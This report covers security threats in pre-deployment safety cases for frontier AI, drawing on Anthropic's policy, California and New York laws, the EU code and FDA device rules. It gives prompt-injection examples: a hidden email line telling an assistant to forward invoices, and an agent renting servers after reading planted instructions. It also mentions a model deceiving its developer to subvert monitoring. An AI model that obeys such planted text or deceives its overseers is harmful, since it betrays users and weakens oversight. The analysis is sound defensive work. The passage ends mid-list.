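# Security threats in pre-deployment safety cases for frontier AI models

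## Safety cases and the three security threats

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or operate the system. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

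Unlike most safety paperwork, a safety case argues for an outcome, namely that the system is safe. A developer can follow every rule in a standard, or run every recommended test, without showing this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a model that runs on its developer's monitored servers doesn't cover the same model running on someone else's machine.

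### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases are a largely British practice, driven in large part by accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces them to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licences and a duty to produce a safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways followed in 1994, both because of the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail accident and because privatisation had split the network among many firms.

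These changes reflected a shift in how Britain regulates danger. The regulator used to write detailed technical rules for operators to follow, but under the newer approach it sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it. The usual goal is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator must keep reducing it unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still works this way. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, at every stage from design to decommissioning.

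Writers on AI often cite aviation as a model, but it offers mixed support for safety cases. Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification has an excellent safety record but does not require safety cases. The best-known warning comes from the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft in which leaking fuel could reach very hot pipes. *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the failures behind the loss, including a safety case that the Ministry of Defence outsourced in 2004 and 2005 and that produced a large amount of paper.

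There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, so the argument for using them for AI rests mostly on their plausibility. According to Sujan and colleagues, industries adopted them because it seems obviously better to spell out safety reasoning than to leave it implicit. A review of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had lowered accident risk. However, a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that the sector still regarded the approach as the most effective one available.

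### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reduces a safety case to a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. People tend to leave out the argument. A table of test scores is evidence, but someone still has to explain why the scores support the claim.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an example in which a developer argues that a model is not capable enough to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. In simplified form, part of their tree looks like this:

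- Top claim: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
  - Claim 1: it poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks.
    - Claim 1.1: it does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
      - Evidence: on a set of hacking exercises, the model scores no higher than the apprentice baseline.
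  - Claim 2: it poses no unacceptable risk through novel attacks.
    - Evidence: plans to monitor for new kinds of attack after release, to revise the case if one appears, and to respond to it.

The arguments are the steps between the lines. The step from the top claim to Claims 1 and 2 is a decomposition, which breaks a broad claim into parts. It works only if the parts cover everything, so the full tree includes a side-claim that they do, and that side-claim needs its own support. The step from Claim 1.1 to the exercise scores is a substitution. It replaces a claim about real attacks, which nobody can safely test, with a claim about exercises that resemble them. The scores support Claim 1.1 only if the resemblance is good, so the developer also has to show that the exercises are a fair proxy, for instance through expert opinion.

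A defeater is a fact or possibility that, if true, would make a claim in the case fail. For example, if the testers prompted the model clumsily, a low score would be weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get out of it. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write defeaters into the tree, where a reviewer can see them and ask what the developer has done about each.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety specialists at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Claim 2 in this tree rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This is a real gap, because a monitoring plan shows, at best, that the developer would notice a novel attack. The developer needs a further argument to show that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

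The two early papers also state the top claim differently. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Goemans and colleagues use no number. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a frontier model against such a threshold, and that attaching test results to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist.

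### Why AI developers took it up, and what they publish now

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, took up safety cases in 2024 because it expected existing safety arguments to become inadequate as models improved. Capability tests were enough for models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Much stronger models might need different arguments, and safety cases would let each developer build an argument around its own technology. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for such models, and it planned to fund and publish "sketches" of parts of one. Two developers had already included the idea in their policies. Anthropic called it an "affirmative case", and Google DeepMind called it a "safety case with red team validation", in which a team of testers tries to break the safety measures.

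Buhl and colleagues describe the practical advantages of safety cases. Writing the argument down exposes its gaps, and when a safeguard stops working, the tree shows which claims depended on it. Regulators need not write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, and companies, which know most about their own systems, bear the burden of proof. However, review takes expertise and judgement, and reviewers may approve a poor case.

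Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers adopted the name "safety case" but dropped much of the method. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." Most AI safety cases justify a finished model at the moment of release. This matters for security because an attacker who tampers with training data does so long before pre-release testing.

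In practice, developers now use other documents for much of what a safety case is meant to do. The most familiar is the model card, or system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities, tests and known risks. Anthropic went further with an earlier policy that required an affirmative case once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult", and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Later that month, it rewrote the policy around Risk Reports.

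Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat model (an account of who might attack, what they want, how they could get it and what harm would follow), the company commits to describing its evidence and mitigations and estimating the residual risk (what remains after the mitigations). Anthropic uses the term "threat model" more loosely, to include harm that a misaligned model might cause without any attacker.

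A Risk Report resembles a safety case but differs greatly in how it treats high risk. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry and still justify going ahead, partly by comparison with its competitors, if its board and its oversight trust approve. British safety regulation, by contrast, recognises a level of risk above which the operator may not run the system. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

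The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires developers that sign it to write a Model Report before putting a covered model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are defeaters, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. The developer must also state a security goal and explain how its protections meet it. The Model Report is probably the closest document now in use to a safety case, although the code does not require an explicit tree of claims. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which new models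 had to comply and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

### Weights, safeguards and adversaries

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the files that store them and enough computing power can run the model. A safeguard is a measure that keeps the model from causing harm, such as refusal training, an output filter or account monitoring. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but filters and monitoring run separately on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

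Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, which lets the thief run and alter the model. Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's login to copy the files to a server abroad. The developer can't filter the stolen copy's outputs or suspend the intruder's account, and a little further training may remove the model's refusals.

Prompt injection requires no access to the developer's systems. An attacker plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a stranger could email a user whose AI assistant manages their inbox and include a line, in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the user may never find out. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get the model to break its own rules.

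A supply-chain compromise is an attack through the software, training data, hardware or contractors that the developer relies on. For example, an attacker might take over the account of a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library and release an update that sends the attacker passwords from every machine that installs it. If the developer's training code loads that library, the attacker gains access to the developer's systems without attacking them directly.

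All three threats involve an adversary, which the traditional terms of safety engineering barely cover. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide that Feakins and colleagues use, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Reserving "hazard" for accidental harm and "threat" for intentional harm is useful because an attacker looks for the places inspectors failed to check, and tries again after failing. Past failure rates are therefore a much weaker guide to threats than to hazards. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. Some engineers now practise security-informed safety, which means checking every claim in a safety case against deliberate attack as well as accident.

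The separation is hard to maintain for frontier models. The tree from Goemans and colleagues would still partly hold after a theft, because it argues that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. A thief could still train the model further, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues leaves a margin for extra training. But developers now rely more on safeguards. Anthropic's plan for preventing the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons depends on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, on access controls and on a search for jailbreaks. Anthropic also recommends that developers of models with such abilities make a strong argument that small groups will not become much more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights."

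That recommendation covers theft, but the same problem arises with the other two threats. Showing that a model is safe as deployed gives little assurance if someone can copy the model, hijack it through what it reads, or tamper with what went into it. This raises the question of whether a safety case should treat these attacks as safety failures and, if so, what the developer would have to prove before release. Medical devices are a useful comparison because a security flaw in one can injure a patient, and because in 2023 US law made cybersecurity a condition of bringing them to market. Regulators and manufacturers have since had several years to learn how well that condition works.

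## When a security breach counts as a safety failure

Before making the first claim in a safety case for a frontier model, the writer should decide whether the case will cover attacks, because this determines who works on it and what evidence they need. The writer could argue only that the model behaves acceptably when people use it as the developer expects, and leave theft, prompt injection and tampering for the security team to document separately. Alternatively, the writer could treat at least some attacks as ways the safety argument can fail.

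### The argument for including attacks

The standard argument for including attacks predates frontier AI. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, made it for infrastructure such as railways and power plants, under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". In their terms, safety means protecting the environment from the system, and security means protecting the system from the environment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

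1. A claim that a system is safe rests on assumptions about the system and its surroundings.
2. An attacker can make some of those assumptions false.
3. Therefore a case that considers only accidents omits some of the ways its top claim could fail, and is incomplete.

They illustrate the first premise with an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient at a set rate. The top claim is that the pump does its job acceptably in use. This depends on trained staff, correct settings and a sound pump. The evaluators examined one pump and the hospital bought another, so the writer must also claim that the supply chain delivers a pump equivalent to the one they examined.

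An attacker could undermine several of these claims, for instance by changing the settings or by replacing the pump's software on its way to the hospital. In the second case, the test results would still be accurate for the pump that was tested, but the hospital would receive a different one. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that safety systems now use the same commodity hardware, software and networks as other systems, and that the isolation engineers used to cite in their defense, custom-built equipment with no outside connection, is often a myth. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016), a shorter restatement of the argument, gives the example of the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders disconnected 30 substations and cut off power to about 80,000 customers.

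The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these two premises. An asteroid strike could also falsify the assumptions in an infusion pump's safety case, but the case doesn't need to cover asteroids. The argument needs a further premise, that attacks are likely enough, given the harm they could do, to affect the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that the hazards stay the same but the judgement of how likely they are to cause an accident may change. This premise is easy to accept in general for a frontier model, because the weights are valuable, the model reads text from strangers, and many people try to get past its safeguards, but it still needs checking for each attack.

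Bloomfield and colleagues then examined how security would affect each claim in their outline, and concluded that a significant portion of the case would have to address security explicitly. The first two columns of the table below summarise part of their analysis, and the third extends it to frontier models.

| Claim about the device | What changes once attack is possible | Counterpart for a frontier model |
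|---|---|---|
| It works acceptably in use | The writer must say who might attack and with what resources | State which attackers the model and its servers must withstand |
| It will go on working | Malicious events count as well as faults, and protections weaken as attackers improve | Expect new jailbreaks to erode refusal training |
| Its settings are correct | Changes need independent checks and tighter access | Limit who can switch off an output filter |
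| The delivered device matches the evaluated one | The claim stays the same but matters much more | Show that the weights on the servers are the ones the testers evaluated |
| The developer has dealt with flaws and hazards | Development tools might insert malicious code or deliberately hide findings | Check the training data and the testing software for tampering |

The last row shows that an attacker can corrupt the evidence as well as the system. Someone who altered the software that scores a model's hacking tests could make a dangerous model look weak, which would falsely reassure a reviewer who read only the scores.

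Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security. This is a point of logic, and I know of no reason to reject it, but it is not evidence that safety cases that consider security prevent more harm. The 2013 analysis used a deliberately simple outline, and work on a realistic system was still under way when it was published.

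### Objections

One objection to including attacks in a safety case is that safety engineers reason from failure rates, which are a poor guide to attackers who keep trying and share whatever works. On this view, including attacks makes guesses look like engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues partly concede this, warning that it will be "problematical" to demonstrate that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

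A safety case that leaves out attacks still depends on an estimate of their likelihood, because its top claim holds only if the chance of a successful attack is close to zero. For most frontier models, that estimate is worse than a rough one would be. The form of the claim has to change. Bloomfield and colleagues separate "design basis" threats, which the designers planned for, from threats beyond the plan, including those nobody has thought of. A developer can argue in some detail that a specified kind of attacker with specified resources would fail. For threats beyond the plan, the developer has to rely more on detecting an attack and recovering from it. A reviewer should be suspicious of a case that gives the yearly probability of theft to two decimal places.

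A safety case is useful because other people can challenge it, but publishing exactly how a developer guards its model weights would help someone steal them. A thorough safety case is itself worth stealing, because attackers could use the details in it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that even project management information and details of development tools could help someone plan an attack.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic gives different readers different versions of a Risk Report. It may cut sensitive material from the public version, but it commits to disclosing that each cut exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The company may withhold from an outside reviewer only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and the reviewer comments publicly on whether the public cuts were reasonable. The policy requires outside review when both the report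 covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the cuts would prevent a public reader from meaningfully judging the conclusions. The company's oversight trust can also request a review.

These arrangements only partly answer the objection. They show that a developer can include secret evidence in a safety case and still have somebody check it. But a claim that only a few people have examined deserves less confidence than one that anyone can challenge, so the case should state who has seen the evidence.

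Safety and security engineers also work differently. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), objects to using the one Chinese word *anquan* for both safety and security. Safety engineers study hazards and failures, and their evidence includes failure rates and proof that they have covered the known hazards. Security engineers study assets and attackers, and their evidence includes blocked attack paths and records of how the organisation handles vulnerabilities. Someone trained in one field may not recognise good evidence in the other.

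Zhao argues that "a security issue may defeat a safety argument" without being the same thing as a safety issue. In Zhao's example, the safety case for a self-driving car claims that the car has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario its engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. Reviewers who treat this only as a safety problem may ask whether the hazard analysis was broad enough, but never ask for a threat model or evidence about the signature check. The difference in methods between safety and security is therefore a reason to have both professions review the case.

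The last objection is that a safety case covering every breach would be unreadable, because large companies deal with phishing emails, lost laptops and leaked passwords all the time. The early work on security-informed safety does little to answer this. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a claim that the system protects the confidentiality of assets with direct information value, such as control algorithms, but that can protect the owner's business without protecting anyone's life. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that nobody wants to pay twice for assurance, and that a conflict between safety and security that emerges late can force a redesign. These are good reasons to do the two kinds of work together, but they don't settle which breaches to leave out.

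### One case or two

There are at least three ways to organise the work. The simplest to describe is a single merged case, with a top claim that the system is safe and secure. Its main advantage is that conflicts between safety and security appear in one place. Netkachova and Bloomfield give the example of railways and power plants that stop when something goes wrong. Stopping is usually safe, but it makes halting the service relatively easy for an attacker. A developer that shuts down its model whenever a monitor raises an alarm would have the same weakness. The drawbacks are that the case includes purely commercial security matters, and that access to all of it may be restricted to protect its most secret evidence.

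Security-informed safety keeps the safety case and its top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues designed the method for organisations that already have a safety case and need to strengthen it, whereas work in avionics aimed to build an integrated approach from scratch. The case covers security only where it affects a safety claim, but the writer has to judge where it does.

The third approach is to write two cases and link them. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, developed this into the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, which Zhao credits to Johnson and Kelly. The two disciplines stay separate and exchange the information each needs at agreed "synchronisation points". At an AI developer, for example, the security team might report each month how many people can copy the weights, and the safety team would check whether its claim about insider theft still held. Johnson tested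 parts of the framework in case studies and found "some utility" in mapping how the two disciplines relate and in spotting organisational gaps, which is modest support. Johnson also lists obstacles, including unclear responsibilities and inadequate processes for accepting risk. A developer should settle both before linking two cases. For instance, it may not be obvious whether the head of security or the person who signs the safety case has the authority to accept a remaining risk of theft.

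Linked safety and security cases can fail when each team assumes the other has argued that security is strong enough to stop the relevant attackers. The safety team writes that the security team protects the weights, the security team writes that it complies with a recognised standard, and neither argues that compliance would stop those attackers.

The best arrangement for a frontier developer is probably a security-informed safety case that draws on a separate, more secret security case. The safety case should contain the full chain of claims from theft or tampering to harm. The security case can contain the details of why a particular attack would fail. Merging the two cases makes more sense for a small system with one team and few secrets.

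### A working test

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a structured case lets the writer divide issues into those that concern only security, those that concern only safety and those that concern both. The following test picks out the security breaches that belong in a safety case: **a breach is a safety failure if it defeats a claim on which the top claim depends.**

To decide whether a breach counts as a safety failure, the writer supposes that it has happened and looks for any claim in the safety case that is now false or has lost its support. The writer then checks whether the top claim still holds without that claim. Suppose the case for a model with dangerous biological knowledge relies on an output filter, and someone steals the weights. The claim that the filter screens every answer is now false, because the thief can run the model without it. If nothing else prevents the harm,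 the top claim fails too. Before release, the developer therefore has to argue either that this theft is sufficiently unlikely or that its consequences would be tolerable.

The test has two weaknesses. The first is that a developer can pass it by narrowing the top claim. If the claim is that the model is safe "provided the weights remain on our servers", theft falls outside its scope and does not defeat it. But much of the argument then depends on the proviso. In the notation that Netkachova and Bloomfield use, claims "asserted as true without justification become assumptions". A reviewer should ask for evidence for any assumption that an attacker has a reason to break. For a proviso about theft, the developer would have to provide most of the evidence it hoped to avoid giving.

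The second weakness concerns backup protections. If a model has both an output filter and account monitoring, the top claim may still hold after one is lost, and the breach would then count as a warning under the test. This is correct only if the two protections fail independently. Accidents often leave the second protection intact, but an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to switch off both.

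Under this test, the amount of damage also matters less than it first appears, because a breach can defeat a claim before it harms anyone. Some regulators draw a related distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, separates a medical device's security risk from its safety risk.

### Hard examples

If a thief copies a private model that is weaker than an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer loses property, but the thief could already have downloaded a better model for free. A top claim that the private model does not materially add to the risk of catastrophe would normally still hold. The security commitment in the EU's code of practice likewise does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download.

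This reasoning is sound, but developers could easily misapply it. The private model has to be weaker than the open one at the dangerous task itself. A model can score lower on general tests and still know more about viruses, especially if the open model's developer removed such material from the training data. A thief might also take an internal version that the developer trained to refuse nothing. Access to a deployed model's weights can also make it easier to find prompts that defeat its refusals, which matters if the deployed version has access to tools and private data that the stolen copy lacks. A developer that relies on the comparison should name the open model and make the comparison separately for each threat model. The comparison also supports only claims about added risk. If the open model is already dangerous, the stolen model may add little risk and still be dangerous itself.

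Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The US government issued an advisory about it in September 2026. A rival can do it through ordinary customer accounts, without copying any weights. The developer may lose much of its commercial lead, but that loss alone does not invalidate a safety claim.

Distillation becomes a safety failure if the safety case assumes that people can use the model's abilities only with the developer's safeguards in place. The risk then depends on how much dangerous ability the rival's model acquires. A filter that blocks answers about weapons also keeps those answers out of the rival's training data, but general skill in reasoning or programming may still transfer, and the rival can add the missing knowledge from elsewhere. A developer could investigate this by distilling its own model under realistic limits and running the usual dangerous-capability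 tests on the result.

Losing a lead can also affect safety less directly. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If distillation let a rival catch up, a condition for the delay would no longer hold, even if every safeguard on Anthropic's own model still worked.

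An intruder who publishes a database of customers' names and billing addresses causes real harm, and privacy law may require the company to act, but the leak does not affect a claim that the model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. It could affect that claim if the database also includes login details for customers with special access. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Someone who stole such a user's credentials could send requests that the classifiers would otherwise block, and the leak would defeat the claim that only trusted people can do so. If the safety case's top claim is instead that a companion chatbot will not seriously harm its users, the publication of their private conversations could defeat it directly.

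Suppose an AI agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and rents 40 cloud servers that its user did not want. The user loses a few thousand dollars and nobody is hurt. If the agent can only rent servers, this may be just a billing problem. But if the same model also operates equipment in a chemical plant, and the safety case for that use depends on the claim that the model ignores planted instructions, the incident is evidence against that claim. The developer then has to show why the attack would not work in the plant, perhaps because the model there never reads outside web pages. If the developer cannot show this, the incident has exposed a safety failure.

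Showing that an attack works in one setting does not establish that it would cause a safety failure in the real system. Netkachova and Bloomfield discuss a 2013 conference talk in which Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that an Android phone could be used to hijack an aeroplane. They write that a proper security-informed safety case would help show that the simulation was unrealistic and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems. A safety case can therefore help a developer rebut a claimed attack as well as acknowledge a real one.

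### Where existing rules draw the line

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective from 8 July 2026, comes close to the working test for theft. The argument it recommends about catastrophic harm "via theft of model weights" appears at three capability thresholds, and the attackers become more formidable at each:

- For a model that could help people with basic technical training to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the argument covers individuals and relatively small teams. The policy suggests precautions against opportunistic theft.
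- For a model that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, it covers well-resourced groups. The policy suggests security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.
- For a model that could automate the work of top research teams, it covers groups with the backing of leading states. The developer also has to consider its own insiders, up to the chief executive.

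These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. At the first threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to keep meeting the recommended standard, but it offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". At the two higher thresholds, the policy extends the argument to unauthorised modification of a model. The thresholds do not mention prompt injection by name, so a developer following them could omit it from a safety case for an agent.

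Two American state laws require developers to report certain events after they happen, and they draw the line much later. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), that "results in death or bodily injury"
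- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The incident in which an agent rented 40 servers falls far below this threshold.

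The incident definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's, but New York gives developers less time to report. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's code differs more fundamentally because it treats the theft of weights as reportable in itself.

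| Rule | When weight theft is reportable | Main deadline | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition as California |
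| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes exfiltration of weights | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The state definitions set a lower bar for reporting deception than for reporting theft. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report before anyone is hurt if the deception demonstrates increased risk, but a stolen model cannot trigger one under the first item until someone dies or is injured. The injury might come years after the theft, and investigators might never connect the two. Both laws do require large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure model weights, but the requirement applies only to "unreleased" weights.

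California and the EU also treat open models differently. California excludes from catastrophic risk any information a model provides that the public can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", and New York uses the same words. Under this exclusion, a developer can cite a textbook to show that its model adds nothing new, but it cannot cite another developer's open-weight model. The EU's exemption allows that comparison, but only for the commitment on security.

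A case writer should not use the state definitions to decide which attacks to include. If an intruder copied the weights of a developer's most dangerous model, the developer might have nothing to report under either state's incident rules, even though the theft would already have invalidated its safety case. The case needs its own, earlier threshold for a safety failure, such as credible evidence that someone outside the company has a copy of the weights.

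## What medical device rules require on cybersecurity

The US law on medical device cybersecurity is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies. Congress passed the section in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It is less than a page long, and the FDA supplies most of the detail in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. Anyone who borrows from these rules for a safety case should know which parts are binding.

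### What the statute requires

The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies to "cyber devices", which it defines as devices that can connect to the internet, have technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and include software that the applicant validated, installed or authorised.

The FDA reads the second condition broadly. Under its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), any device that could connect to the internet meets the condition, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to connect. Bluetooth, a USB socket or a serial port is enough, so a pump with a USB socket that only service engineers use qualifies.

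The manufacturer of a cyber device has three duties:

1. It must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities that come to light after sale, "in a reasonable time". The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is an orderly process for receiving reports of flaws and telling users about them.
2. It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must make patches available. Patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities follow a "reasonably justified regular cycle". Patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks must come "as soon as possible out of cycle".
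3. It must provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the device's software components, including commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf ones.

The statute does not specify how many days a manufacturer has to release a patch. It requires the manufacturer only to make patches available, so a hospital can leave a pump unpatched for years without putting the manufacturer in breach of this duty. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can install fixes itself.

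These duties apply only when a manufacturer applies to market a device. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, applications submitted before 29 March 2023 are exempt, and the law applies to an older device only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review. Section 524B doesn't apply to devices that need no premarket application, although the FDA's advice still does.

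The table below separates what the statute requires from what the FDA recommends.

| Item | Section 524B | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for flaws found after sale | Required | Name the people responsible, the sources they monitor and the time needed to release a patch |
| Patches | Required, regularly or urgently depending on the flaw | Justify the length of the regular cycle |
| SBOM | Required | Make it machine-readable and give the support status of each component |
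| Secure processes | Required, without details | Demonstrate them with the documents below |
| System diagrams | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| Threat model | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| Security risk assessment | Not mentioned | Recommended, separately from the safety risk assessment |
| Penetration testing | Not mentioned | Recommended, with the test report |
| Security information in the labelling | Not mentioned | Recommended |

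Omitting a threat model does not by itself violate section 524B, but the manufacturer must still give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and would need another way to show which attacks it had considered. The statute also lets the FDA decide what information applicants must supply to show that they meet the requirements, and lets it add requirements through regulation, so the agency's advice is probably hard to ignore in practice.

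### From advice to law

In October 2014, the FDA published guidance on cybersecurity in premarket applications. It asked manufacturers to identify threats and vulnerabilities, assess their likelihood and impact, choose mitigations and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In December 2016, it added *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which covers devices already on sale. Both were voluntary, though they built on an existing legal duty to analyse risk and validate software.

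Several incidents then showed how cyberattacks could affect patients. The FDA cites the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. The agency drafted new premarket guidance in April 2022. Congress passed legislation that December, using text that Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes advice on cybersecurity info to include in device submissions* traces to a bill called the PATCH Act.

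The new law let the FDA refuse to accept an application that lacked the required cybersecurity information. To give manufacturers time to adjust, the FDA announced in a March 2023 notice, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), that it generally would not refuse an application on this ground alone before 1 October 2023, but "may" do so afterwards. From that date, it also required most applications under the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, to use an electronic template. The FDA puts an application on hold if the template's cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

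Passing these checks shows only that the manufacturer has supplied the documents. During its main review, the FDA judges whether the device is secure. In one FDA example, alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. Reviewers may ask for more performance data. If the data are inadequate, the agency would probably find the software not equivalent to the earlier product, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

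In September 2023, the FDA replaced its 2014 advice with a longer document, also titled *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023). The June 2025 version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), added a section on how to comply with section 524B. The next version, issued on 3 February 2026, tied the advice to a new quality management rule that had taken effect the day before. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA issued this version under a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications.

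The quality rule governs how a manufacturer designs, produces and maintains its devices, and it incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Because cybersecurity is linked to this rule, much of the evidence in an application should come from records the manufacturer kept during development. The FDA wants security "built in" to a device and not "bolted on" afterwards. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to AI safety cases whose arguments begin with a finished model.

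### A submission for an infusion pump

The FDA expects more documentation for devices with greater cybersecurity risk. An unconnected thermometer needs little, but a thermometer in a safety-critical control loop needs much more.

A manufacturer wants to sell an infusion pump to hospitals. Nurses set doses at a central server, which sends commands to 300 pumps over Wi-Fi. The server encrypts each command, but the pumps do not check whether they have already carried it out. An attacker on the network could record a command for an extra dose of a strong painkiller and send it again without decrypting it.

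A reviewer first needs to see how the system works. The manufacturer supplies diagrams and explanations, which the FDA calls architecture views, of four kinds:

- The global view covers the pumps, the server, the hospital network and the manufacturer's update server.
- The multi-patient harm view shows how the system would resist or respond to an attack on many pumps at once.
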